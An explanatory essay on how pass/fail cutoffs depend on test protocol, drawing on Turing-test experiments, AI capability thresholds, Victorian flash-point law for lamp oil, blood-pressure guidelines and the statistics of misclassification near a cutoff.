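# Pass/fail thresholds in AI capability evaluations and their dependence on the test protocol

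## The parts of a threshold test

A threshold test sorts objects into two classes by comparing a measured value with a cutoff. Statisticians call this sorting binary classification. A roadside inspector who weighs lorries and stops those above the legal limit runs a threshold test, and so does a laboratory that classes a liquid as flammable by its flash point, roughly the lowest temperature at which its vapour will catch fire. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) run threshold tests on their own models to find out whether a model is capable enough, for instance at breaking into computer systems, to need stronger safeguards. They usually give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes.

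A threshold test has four parts: a property of interest, a test protocol, a cutoff and a decision rule. The property of interest is what the tester wants to know, such as the damage a lorry will do to a bridge. The test protocol is everything the tester fixes about how to measure: the apparatus, the conditions, the number of attempts and the scoring. The decision rule turns the readings and their uncertainty into a verdict. A simple rule compares one reading with the cutoff. A stricter one might require three readings on the same side of the cutoff, or a reading that clears it by some margin.

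Let M(x, P) be the reading that protocol P gives for object x, and let c be the cutoff. Under the simple rule, x belongs to the upper class when M(x, P) ≥ c. Changing x, P or c can change the verdict, so the same object can be classified differently under another protocol or cutoff. The formula doesn't include the property of interest, so the tester has to argue separately that M tracks it, and that argument can fail even when every number is right.

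### The Turing test, taken apart

The Turing test is the oldest well-known test of AI, and people have disputed each of its parts. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and must decide which is which. The property of interest is thinking. The typed messages are part of the protocol, and Turing chose them so that voice and appearance would not count.

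Later in the same paper he predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would get a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator would then be wrong at least 30% of the time. This is a modest level, since tossing a coin would give the wrong answer 50% of the time. A machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would still lose to the human in most games.

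Turing may not have meant 30% as a cutoff. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, points out that Turing predicted the figure but never made it the condition for passing. Turing's opening pages set a different standard. He first describes the game with a hidden man and woman, in which the man tries to mislead the interrogator, and then asks whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. On that reading the cutoff isn't a fixed number, and a tester has to run the man-and-woman game to find it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both readings and a third, on which interrogators have to take the machine for the human more often than they would by tossing a coin. Its entry on the test also holds that Turing set no duration for the game, which implies that the five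 minutes were only part of his forecast.

The University of Reading nevertheless used the forecast as a pass mark. In June 2014 it announced, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which plays a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test at an event in London. Under the stated rule, a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute typed conversations. Each of the 30 judges held five rounds, every round with one human and a different one of five machines, so each judge met Goostman once. Goostman fooled ten of them, or 33%.

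Eugene Goostman passed the organisers' threshold by one judge. If it had convinced nine of the thirty judges instead of ten, its score would have been exactly 30%, which satisfies Turing's wording (at most 70% correct) but not the organisers' (more than 30% wrong). According to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, the program had convinced 29.17% of the judges at a similar event two years earlier, which falls short under either wording.

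The protocol also defined a wrong identification broadly. In *Can machines think?*, the organisers' own account, Warwick and Shah (2015) explain that judges could mark each hidden party as human, machine, or "unsure". They counted a game for Goostman when the judge did not make the right identification. Under that definition, a judge who could not decide counted as much in the program's favour as one who believed it was human. The university had made the stronger claim that the program convinced a third of the judges it was human.

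Critics mostly did not dispute the count of ten. Aaronson's complaint about the 30% figure concerns the cutoff. Another rebuttal, *No the Turing test has not been passed* (2014), disputes the link between the reading and the property of interest. It found Goostman's replies no better in kind than those of other chatbots, which all resemble ELIZA, a 1960s program that works by simple rules. Goostman's invented character helped it here because, as one of its developers explained in the university's announcement, a thirteen-year-old boy can reasonably not know everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the two disputes. Whether a machine meets the 70% figure is an empirical question, but whether a machine that meets it thinks is a conceptual question that further games would not settle.

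### One model, two prompts

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a much more careful experiment with large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose one as the human, with no option to answer "unsure". The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

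The machine witnesses included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Jones and Bergen tested with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They call the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human its win rate. Across both groups of participants, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with the persona prompt and 36% with the minimal prompt.

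| GPT-4.5 with | Win rate, both groups | Cutoff: more than 30% | Cutoff: at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| persona prompt | 73% | pass | pass |
| minimal prompt | 36% | pass | fail |

Both rows show the same model. The choice of prompt determines whether it passes at the 50% cutoff but doesn't affect the result at the 2014 cutoff.

The pooled figures combine two groups of interrogators with different results. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games against Prolific participants (42.1%) but only 18 of 65 against undergraduates (27.7%), which is below even the 30% mark. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test one another on common ground, such as campus lunch spots and current slang. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" without defining one, and here the choice of interrogators is enough to change whether GPT-4.5 passes at 30%.

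Jones and Bergen's decision rule also differed from the simple one in the table. A machine passed unless its win rate was significantly below 50%, meaning so far below that chance would rarely produce the gap. By this rule, GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passes among Prolific participants, because chance alone would give a result as low as its 42.1% in 76 games about 9% of the time. It fails among undergraduates. The rule is awkward because a small sample makes it easier to pass. The same 42.1% over twice as many games would have been significantly below 50%, and so a fail. Jones and Bergen were aware of the general problem. They included ELIZA among the witnesses to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, and they also tried a harder rule, a win rate significantly above 50%, which GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt met in both groups.

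The lower cutoff, 30%, is a poor test of whether a machine thinks, because ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, nearly reached it among Prolific participants. ELIZA won 23% of its games overall and 27.4% (20 of 73) in that group, where two more wins would have put it over 30%. Goostman's 33% came from a different protocol, so the two programs' results are not directly comparable.

Five minutes may also be too short. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used the newer GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the persona prompt. Because the model changed, that figure is hard to compare with the earlier 73%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was tested in both versions with the persona prompt, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones.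 With samples of this size, the drop could be due to chance, and the model passed both versions under their rule.

Jones and Bergen think a model that needs the persona prompt can still pass. Every system needs some instructions, they argue, and a language model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into the model and dispense with the prompt. Jones and Bergen concede, however, that the failure under the minimal prompt is meaningful. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human takes. The verdict depends on what is being tested. GPT-4.5 together with a page of directions passed, but GPT-4.5 left to find its own way of seeming human mostly did not.

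### Scores, harnesses and capability thresholds

Most tests of AI abilities are benchmarks, and few use human interrogators. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts Turing's game, an open conversation that compares a machine with a person, with benchmarks, which typically compare machines with each other on the same questions. A score of 62% becomes a pass or a fail only when somebody adds a cutoff and a decision rule. The score depends on the protocol as well as the model, because a change in the time allowed or the number of attempts could have produced a different figure.

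A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To have it repair a program or search a network, testers run it through a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), which consists of the prompts, the tools and the control software that passes the results of each step back to the model and eventually stops the run. The persona prompt is about the simplest possible harness, and it raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. Jones and Bergen did some elicitation before their main experiment, when they tried five prompts on seven models and kept the ones that worked best. If they had used only the minimal prompt, they would have reported that GPT-4.5 fails, and readers could not have told from its 36% score that other instructions could double it. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a weak harness,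 while a high score is stronger evidence of what the model can do, provided that it did not cheat or see the answers in training. Turing reasoned similarly about his game, since he took success in it as sufficient for thinking but not as necessary.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. Several developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks. Writing a threshold down in advance is meant to tie the safeguards to what a model can do, whatever its size or release date, and to help outsiders hold the developer to its commitment when a finished model is waiting for release. A model that "passes" has reached the threshold and needs more protection. Low scores matter most to a developer worried about dangerous abilities, because they would justify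 going ahead without extra protection.

Developers usually state these thresholds in words. A typical one, invented here, is that the model can give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers can't measure substantial help directly, so they choose one or more indicators, which are evaluations with numerical cutoffs, and treat the results as evidence. Suppose the indicator is a set of 100 questions about laboratory work, with a cutoff of 80 correct answers. A model that gets 81 crosses the cutoff but may still be below the capability threshold if book knowledge is of little use in the lab. A model that gets 75 may be above the threshold if it can guide a novice through practical steps that the questions leave out. Raising the cutoff to 85 would change the first model's result on the indicator but not its ability to help someone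 make a weapon.

Turing's paper has both layers, a question in words (can machines think?) and a number (30% after five minutes), and the two experiments connect them differently. The Reading organisers presented a result just above 30% as a historic milestone in AI. Jones and Bergen, who tested a machine that scored 73%, conclude more narrowly that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and that no single test could settle whether it is intelligent. As part of their evidence, they report that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning, as most of Turing's own example questions do, in only 12%.

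## Why a cutoff needs a stated test method

A liquid's measured flash point, the temperature at which its vapour first catches fire, depends partly on the cup the laboratory uses. An open cup and one with a lid normally give different temperatures for the same liquid. A law that sets a limit of 100 °F without naming a test therefore leaves it unclear which liquids the limit covers.

### How the two cups work

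The New Zealand Gazette's *Technical Instructions for Testing Flashing-Point of Oils*, from 1928, describe a closed-cup test in enough detail for a reader to carry it out. For an oil expected to flash near 73 °F (23 °C), the tester fills a bath with water at 130 °F, cools the oil cup to 60 °F or below, and pours in oil until it is level with the point of a gauge inside the cup. The tester presses the lid on, adjusts the test flame to match the size of a small bead on the lid, and lowers the cup into the bath to warm the oil. At 63 °F the tester presses a trigger, and clockwork draws back a slide in the lid, dips the flame into the cup and lifts it out again, all in exactly two seconds. If nothing flashes, the tester rewinds the clockwork and tries again at 64 °F, then at each further degree.

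If the oil flashes within 8 degrees of the starting temperature, the result doesn't count. The tester throws the sample away and starts again with fresh oil, 10 degrees below the temperature of the first flash. After a flash at 70 °F, for example, the second attempt starts at 60 °F.

Open-cup tests are simpler. In the Cleveland test, which the American standards body ASTM approved in 1921, the tester heats about 70 ml of liquid in a brass cup on a hot plate and periodically passes a flame over the surface. The heating is also much faster. *The Development of Flash Point Testing*, an article by staff of Koehler Instrument, which makes the apparatus, gives 5 to 6 °C a minute for the last part of the Cleveland test and 1 °C a minute for the modern version of the closed-cup test.

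A flash needs a certain concentration of vapour in the air above the liquid. A lid traps the vapour, so the air reaches that concentration while the liquid is still fairly cool. In an open cup, some of the vapour drifts away, so the liquid has to get hotter. A closed-cup test therefore gives a lower flash point. The gap varies between liquids, as these figures from Anton Paar, another instrument maker, show.

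| Liquid | Closed cup | Open cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | 40 °C | 43 °C | 3 °C |
| Toluene | 4 °C | 7 °C | 3 °C |
| Methanol | 10 °C | 16 °C | 6 °C |
| Acetone | −17 °C | −9 °C | 8 °C |
| n-Butanol | 29 °C | 44 °C | 15 °C |

Until 2012 the US workplace safety regulator classed a liquid as flammable if its flash point was below 37.8 °C (100 °F). The solvent n-butanol falls within that class if its flash point is taken as 29 °C, but outside it if the figure used is 44 °C.

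### Britain's change from 100 °F to 73 °F

Victorian households burned petroleum oil in lamps, and Parliament wanted to keep the most dangerous kinds out of ordinary shops and homes. An Act of 1862 restricted oil that gave off flammable vapour below 100 °F, but did not specify a test. Henry Letheby, chemical analyst to the City of London, had recommended that limit because, in his experience, ordinary storerooms and lamps never got that hot. An Act of 1868 added an open-cup test, and an Act of 1871 kept both the test and the limit. In 1879 Parliament adopted a closed cup designed by the chemist Sir Frederick Abel and lowered the limit to 73 °F.

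Parliament appears to have converted the limit from one test to another when it replaced 100 °F with 73 °F. Without their tests, the two numbers look like a relaxation of 27 degrees, since the restrictions apply only to oil that flashes below the limit. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record of a debate on 15 March 1899, covers a Bill that would have raised the limit to 100 °F in Abel's closed cup. Both sides accepted Abel's finding, reported in 1876 after a long series of experiments, that his cup read 27 degrees lower than the open one. One opponent of the Bill argued that the 1879 Act had left the line where it was and only improved how it was measured. Another, who had sat on the select committee on petroleum, called 73 °F the proper name of the 1871 flash point. Nobody in the debate called 73 °F a stricter limit than the old one. Hansard also records that Earl Beauchamp, speaking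 in the Lords in 1879, described the new Bill as the outcome of experiments.

In the notation of the first section, M(x, open) ≈ M(x, Abel) + 27 for a lamp oil x. A reading of at least 100 in the open cup then goes with a reading of at least 73 in Abel's, and the two rules restrict the same oils. Take an oil that flashes at 80 °F in Abel's cup:

| Law or proposal | Test | Restricts oil that flashes below | Reading for this oil | Result |
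|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act of 1871 | open cup | 100 °F | about 107 °F | unrestricted |
| Act of 1879 | Abel's closed cup | 73 °F | 80 °F | unrestricted |
| Bill of 1899 | Abel's closed cup | 100 °F | 80 °F | restricted |

Most British lamp oil flashed between 73 and 100 °F. One opponent of the Bill put the amount at roughly 100 million of the about 160 million gallons traded each year. The Bill would have moved all of this oil into the restricted class, although its supporters described the change as a return to the old limit.

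Their argument for that description concerned 1868 more than 1879. The Bill's mover told the House that in 1868 the government had asked three chemists, Letheby, Abel and John Attfield, to devise a test. Their report of 4 June kept the limit of 100 °F and specified that the cup be only half full of oil and the flame pass close to the surface. The trade appealed against it. By 15 June the Bill contained a different test, in which the tester filled the cup to the brim and passed the flame a quarter of an inch above the oil. The vapour of lamp oil is heavier than air, so much of it flowed over the edge and never reached the flame. According to the mover, the chemists' half-full cup gave results within three degrees of Abel's later closed cup, while the brimful cup differed by 27 degrees.

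If that account is right, the effective threshold did drop by between 24 and 30 degrees on Abel's scale in eleven days in June 1868, while the number in the Bill stayed at 100. The mover was arguing for his own Bill, and the minister who replied dismissed the three chemists as ancient history and pointed out that nobody had spoken of 27 degrees until eleven years later. The second objection is weak, because the difference between two cups doesn't depend on when somebody measures it.

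Another supporter compared the 1879 Act to giving the right time to a man whose slow watch had made him 27 minutes late every day, then telling him to keep arriving 27 minutes late. In making this comparison, the supporter conceded that the man's arrival time hadn't changed. The supporters were really disputing whether Parliament should have preserved the set of oils that passed the old test or the temperature that Letheby had picked for a reason.

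They had good evidence on Letheby's reason. Alfred Spencer and Stevenson McAdam measured the temperature of the oil in burning lamps in 161 experiments. After three to five hours, the oil was below 73 °F in only 10 of them and above 100 °F in 13. An oil that only just met the 73 °F limit would therefore have reached its flash point in nearly every lamp. A lamp's reservoir is also a closed space, so Abel's cup imitates it better than an open one does. Opponents answered that bad lamps caused most of the accidents and that the change would make the poor pay more for light. They quoted Sir Vivian Majendie, an expert witness, who had conceded that the change would prevent some accidents but thought the gain too small for the disadvantages. Neither answer shows that the oil in lamps stays below 73 °F, but the limit was left unchanged.

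Comparisons with other countries had the same problem. One supporter complained that New York had banned oil with a flash point under 100 °F and that American companies were sending it to Britain. In 1902, the Home Secretary told the Commons that New York and Pennsylvania used a fire test, which finds the temperature at which oil ignites and burns in an open cup (Hansard, 1902). He said their limits were equivalent to about 73 °F for New York and 63 °F for Pennsylvania on Abel's test. Unless New York had changed its law in the meantime, its limit was about the same as Britain's.

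### Properties that a method defines

A single conversion figure works only if every liquid has the same gap between its flash points in the two cups. Suppose the average gap for lamp oils is 27 °F, but one oil has a gap of 20 °F and flashes at 75 °F in Abel's cup and 95 °F in the open one. The 1871 Act would have restricted this oil and the 1879 Act would not, even though the two limits match on average. In the table of pure liquids, the gap ranges from 3 to 15 °C.

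ASTM warns against converting results between test methods in most of its own flash-point methods for petroleum products. The warning, as Koehler Instrument quotes it, is that the value depends on the apparatus's design and condition and on the procedure, so flash point can be defined only in terms of a standard test method, and no general correlation between methods is certain to hold. Measurement specialists, or metrologists, call such a property method-defined or operationally defined. An open-cup test and a closed-cup test can give different flash points for butanol and both be right, whereas if a tape measure and a laser give different lengths for a table, at least one of them is wrong. An AI model's benchmark score is also method-defined, though it is less clear that the ability behind it is.

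The choice of method should depend on the danger, however. The closed-cup test simulates a flame getting into a sealed tank, and the open-cup test simulates a spill. Somebody who stores solvent in drums should therefore use the closed cup, and somebody who pours it into open trays should use the open cup. Either way, they should state the method beside the flash point.

A law may need to do more than name the test, because small details of the protocol can matter. The *Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928* specifies the dimensions of the test cup. Its internal diameter must be 2 inches, give or take 0.05, and the point of the gauge that marks the oil level must be 0.7 inches below the rim, give or take 0.005. Before 1879, testers in London had less guidance. Grace's Guide's *Petroleum Association* records that the trade's own testers and those of the Board of Works reached different conclusions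 about imported oil, and that people hoped Abel's apparatus would settle the disagreement.

India and Britain both used Abel's test, but their officials could still reach opposite verdicts on the same oil. In June 1882, as Hansard records, the Secretary of State for India, the Marquess of Hartington, told the Commons that inspectors in India had rejected four cargoes of petroleum, 2.5 million gallons in all, although the merchants had documents to show that they had taken every precaution to meet the standard. Inspectors in Bombay had also refused samples the previous autumn, but testers in London admitted identical ones. Abel himself was unsure whether a test meant for a temperate climate could be trusted in India, though Hartington's answer doesn't establish that heat caused the disagreement. The Government of India planned a temporary law to admit oil that New York's public inspectors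 had certified, since rejecting the cargoes would have removed about a quarter of the year's imports.

Air pressure is another part of the conditions. When the pressure is low, a given amount of vapour makes up a larger share of the air above the liquid, so the liquid flashes at a lower temperature. Under the 1928 instructions in The New Zealand Gazette, the tester corrects for this by adding 1.6 °F for every inch by which the barometer stands below 30 inches, and then rounds to the nearest whole degree. The instructions give the example of an oil that flashes at 72 °F with the barometer at 27.1 inches, roughly the pressure 800 metres above sea level:

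72 + 1.6 × (30 − 27.1) = 76.64, which rounds to 77 °F.

The raw reading is below 73 °F and the corrected one is above it. Near the limit, the weather alone can change the classification. If the observed flash point is 72 °F and the barometer is a third of an inch below normal, the correction adds just over half a degree and the result rounds to 73 °F, so the oil counts as not below the limit.

The size of the steps between checks matters in the same way. Oil companies measure pour point, the lowest temperature at which an oil still flows, by cooling a jar of it and tilting the jar every 3 °C to see whether the oil moves. Suppose an oil flows down to −11 °C and a buyer's maximum pour point is −10 °C. The tester sees movement at −9 °C and none at −12 °C, reports −9 °C, and the oil fails. If the tester had checked every 1 °C, the reported pour point would have been −11 °C and the oil would have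 passed.

Lawmakers can also set the number in one place and the method in another. A 1972 Irish law defines petroleum spirit as petroleum that gives off inflammable vapour below 73 °F at normal atmospheric pressure, and lets the minister prescribe the test method and apparatus. The minister can easily adopt a better instrument, but could also exempt some liquids from the rules by choosing an open cup, without any change to the 73 °F in the Act.

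### A new cutoff for the same diesel

A cutoff can also change while the test method stays the same. In 2012 the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), aligned its rules with a United Nations system for labelling chemicals. Until then, OSHA had called liquids flammable if their flash point was below 37.8 °C, and combustible if it was between 37.8 °C and about 93 °C. Afterwards it called all these liquids flammable and divided them into four categories, while companies kept using closed-cup tests.

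Diesel fuel has a flash point between about 52 and 96 °C, depending on the blend. In 2012 OSHA reclassified nearly all of it from combustible to flammable. A diesel with a flash point of 55 °C became a category 3 flammable liquid, and one with a flash point of 65 °C became category 4, although the hazard statement OSHA requires on a category 4 label is "Combustible liquid". Neither fuel had become easier to ignite, but a count of the flammable liquids in American warehouses would have shown a large increase after the change.

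### Blood pressure

Doctors face the same problem with high blood pressure, but they have a better way to check a cutoff against the outcomes they care about. Medical researchers can follow patients for years, count heart attacks and strokes, and assign patients to different treatments at random. The MPs of 1899 compared lamp deaths in Iowa and London, which differed in many ways besides their oil.

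A blood-pressure reading has two numbers, the systolic pressure when the heart contracts and the diastolic pressure between beats. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg, and a person who reaches either number has the condition. They estimated that the change raised the share of US adults with hypertension from about 32% to about 46%, based on the same adults and the same readings. The organisations had evidence that people with pressures between the two cutoffs already ran a higher risk of heart disease and stroke. They recommended drugs for only some of the newly included patients, so treatment rose much less than diagnoses.

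How a clinic measures blood pressure can change the reading by more than those ten points. In a routine visit, a doctor or nurse often measures it once, perhaps while talking to the patient. With automated unattended measurement, the patient sits alone in a quiet room while a machine takes several readings and averages them. In a 2019 review, Roerecke, Kaczorowski and Myers pooled studies that compared the two methods. Where the automated systolic reading was 130 mm Hg or more, routine readings averaged 14.5 mm Hg higher. Readings that staff took more carefully, under research conditions, were still 7 mm Hg higher.

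A patient with an automated systolic reading of 134 and normal diastolic pressure would read about 148 at a routine visit, given the average gap between the two methods. Under the old cutoff, this patient had hypertension only by the routine reading, but under the new one they have it by both. The clinic reading to which the cutoff applies depends heavily on the procedure, although blood pressure isn't fully method-defined, since a doctor can measure it directly with a tube in an artery.

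A blood pressure cutoff backed by good evidence on outcomes still depends on the measurement method, because the evidence comes from readings taken in a particular way. In SPRINT, a large American trial that reported in 2015, doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in one group of patients and below 140 in the other. The lower-target group had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and other serious cardiovascular events. Staff measured pressure with automated devices after five minutes of rest, and at many sites they left the patient alone for at least part of the procedure. Routine readings are often higher than readings taken this way, so for many patients, a doctor who aims for 120 on routine readings would be aiming for a lower pressure than the trial tested.

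## Errors near the cutoff

An AI model's test score varies between runs even when the protocol stays the same, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. This variation often changes the verdict when the score is near the cutoff, but rarely when it is far away. The probability of a wrong verdict near the cutoff is easy to calculate.

A model's true score is the average it would get if the tester repeated the same protocol endlessly. On a test with a cutoff of 50, a model with a true score of 47 can still reach the cutoff by chance. If its individual scores are normally distributed around 47 with a standard error of 3, about two thirds of them fall between 44 and 50, and 16% are 50 or higher. Those 16% are false positives, because the model's true score is below the cutoff. A model with a true score of 53 has the same 16% chance of a false negative, a score below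 50.

For a true value μ, a cutoff c and a standard error σ, the formula is

P(reading ≥ c) = Φ((μ − c) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre. Only the distance from the cutoff in standard errors matters. At 47 the object is one standard error below, and Φ(−1) is 0.16. At 41 it is three below, and the chance of a false positive falls to 0.1%.

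### Guard bands

A tester who fears false negatives more than false positives can flag objects with readings below the cutoff. In the example, the tester might flag every object that reads 45.1 or more. The gap between 45.1 and 50, called a guard band, is 1.64 standard errors wide because a normally distributed reading falls at least that far below the true value only 5% of the time.

| True value | Chance of a flag, acting at 50 | Chance of a flag, acting at 45.1 |
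|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 44 | 2% | 36% |
| 47 | 16% | 74% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 53 | 84% | 99.6% |

A guard band reduces misses only by increasing false alarms. For an object exactly at the cutoff, the guard band cuts the miss rate from 50% to 5%, but the tester now flags an object with a true value of 47 about 74% of the time.

Guard bands are routine in industry and law enforcement. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives the example of a radar gun with a standard error of 2% of the measured speed. If the limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke it, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The guide also describes an international standard for manufactured parts that puts the guard band on the other side of the limit. A part passes only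 if its measurement is inside the permitted range by at least two standard errors, which leaves at most a 2.3% chance that an accepted part is out of range. A developer who flags a model at 45.1 follows the manufacturing rule, under which doubt about the measurement counts against the item being tested.

The guard band has to be wider when the tester knows the standard error only roughly. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory screens animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2.00 µg/L. The laboratory estimates a measurement error of 0.20 µg/L from ten samples and multiplies it by 1.83 instead of 1.64 to allow for the small number of samples, so it treats readings of 2.37 µg/L or higher as suspect. An AI developer who estimates the spread of a score from ten runs should make the same allowance.

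Some decision rules allow a third outcome besides pass and fail. Eurachem, a network of European chemistry laboratories, added rules with conditional or inconclusive results to the second edition of its guide. In the running example, a tester could clear objects that read below 45.1, flag those above 54.9 and call the rest inconclusive. An object with a true value of 47 would then be inconclusive 73% of the time. An inconclusive result describes the evidence fairly, but a developer still has to release the model or hold it back, so the rule must also specify what happens in that case.

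### Counting successes

AI testers often let a model attempt a task several times and count the successes. Suppose the cutoff is a true success rate of 50%, and a model passes if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. Adding these up from k = 5 to k = 10 gives the chance of passing, shown in the first column of results below. The other two columns show the chance if the tester passes the model at 3 successes or gives it 100 attempts.

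| True success rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | At least 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 32% | below 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 83% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 99% | 98% |

Ten attempts are too few to tell 40% from 60% reliably. A model with a true rate of 40% passes 37% of the time, and one with 60% fails 17% of the time. Acting at 3 successes is a guard band in whole steps. It misses a model with a true rate of 50% about 5% of the time but flags most models at 40%. A hundred attempts separate 40% from 60% well, although a model at exactly 50% is still close to a coin toss. (A rule that asks for one success in any of ten attempts has a much lower cutoff and is really a different test.)

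A single attempt can be badly misleading when the task is long. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools, on office work such as an expense claim. On the expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A single run of each model could therefore have ranked either one higher.

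A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed some of the time. A model with success rate p fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10 this drops to 5% at p = 26%, so a tester who sees no success in ten attempts can exclude only rates above 26% with 95% confidence. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three). Ten straight failures are strong evidence that a model falls below a 50% cutoff, because a model with a true rate of 50% would produce them only about once in a thousand tests. They are much weaker evidence that it falls below a 10% cutoff, because a model with a rate of 10% would produce them 35% of the time.

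For dangerous outputs, the relevant rates may be far lower than 10%. In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests, there is a 73% chance that none of the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT test set will produce one, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). To get that probability below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets reviewed there has 2,100. For a harmful rate of 1 in 100, they would need only 299, and seven of the eight sets have more than that. If none of 2,100 requests produces a harmful answer, a developer can still report an upper bound of 0.14% on the harmful rate without further testing.

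### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of objects truly above the cutoff that a test classes as above, and specificity is the share truly below it that the test classes as below. Suppose every object in the running example has a true value of either 50 or 47. If the tester acts on readings of 50 or more, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 84%. Lowering that threshold to 45.1 raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 26%.

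Each possible acting point gives such a pair. A plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for all acting points is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. With normal error and two kinds of object that lie d standard errors apart, the curve is

sensitivity = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + d),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Here d is 1. A guard band moves the tester along the curve, whereas a more precise measurement raises the whole curve. If nine times as many independent measurements reduce the standard error from 3 to 1, d becomes 3. The tester can then act at 48.4 and still catch 95% of the objects at 50, but flags only 9% of those at 47, down from 74%.

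The probability that a flagged object is above the cutoff depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and also on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all tested objects that are truly above the cutoff. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 tested objects are above the cutoff. The tester correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Half of the flags are therefore false, even though the test classifies 90% of each group correctly.

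The OIML guide gives an example with real tolerances. A machine makes resistors, and 90 in 100 meet their specification. The factory measures each one and uses a small guard band to avoid shipping bad ones. It rejects 16 of every 100 resistors, including 7 good ones. This screening lowers the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%.

A rising base rate has the opposite effect, and AI developers should expect one because more models will truly be above any fixed capability threshold as models improve. With the 90% test, about 1% of the unflagged models are really above the cutoff when the prevalence is 10%, and 10% are when it is 50%. The same clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a stronger new model than for its predecessor. The factory can estimate its base rate from a large sample of resistors, but an AI developer has only a handful of earlier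 models and has to use judgement.

### The costs of the two errors

The costs of the errors determine how sure a tester should be before flagging. Let p be the probability that the object is above the cutoff, given its reading and everything else the tester knows. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP), where C(FP) is the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is cheaper when

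p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the tester should flag the object when the probability that its true value is above 50 exceeds 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the tester should flag it when that probability exceeds 5%. With no prior knowledge, the probability is Φ((reading − 50)/3), which reaches 5% at a reading of 45.1. So the guard band in the example suits a tester who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A tester with good independent reasons to think the object is well below 50 should only flag it at a higher reading.

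Nobody can say exactly how much harm would come from failing to notice that a model can help build a weapon, but a rough ratio of that harm to the harm from a false alarm is often enough. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times, the acting point moves only from 45.1 to 43.0. False alarms still do harm, since they delay useful models and restrict people who mean no harm.

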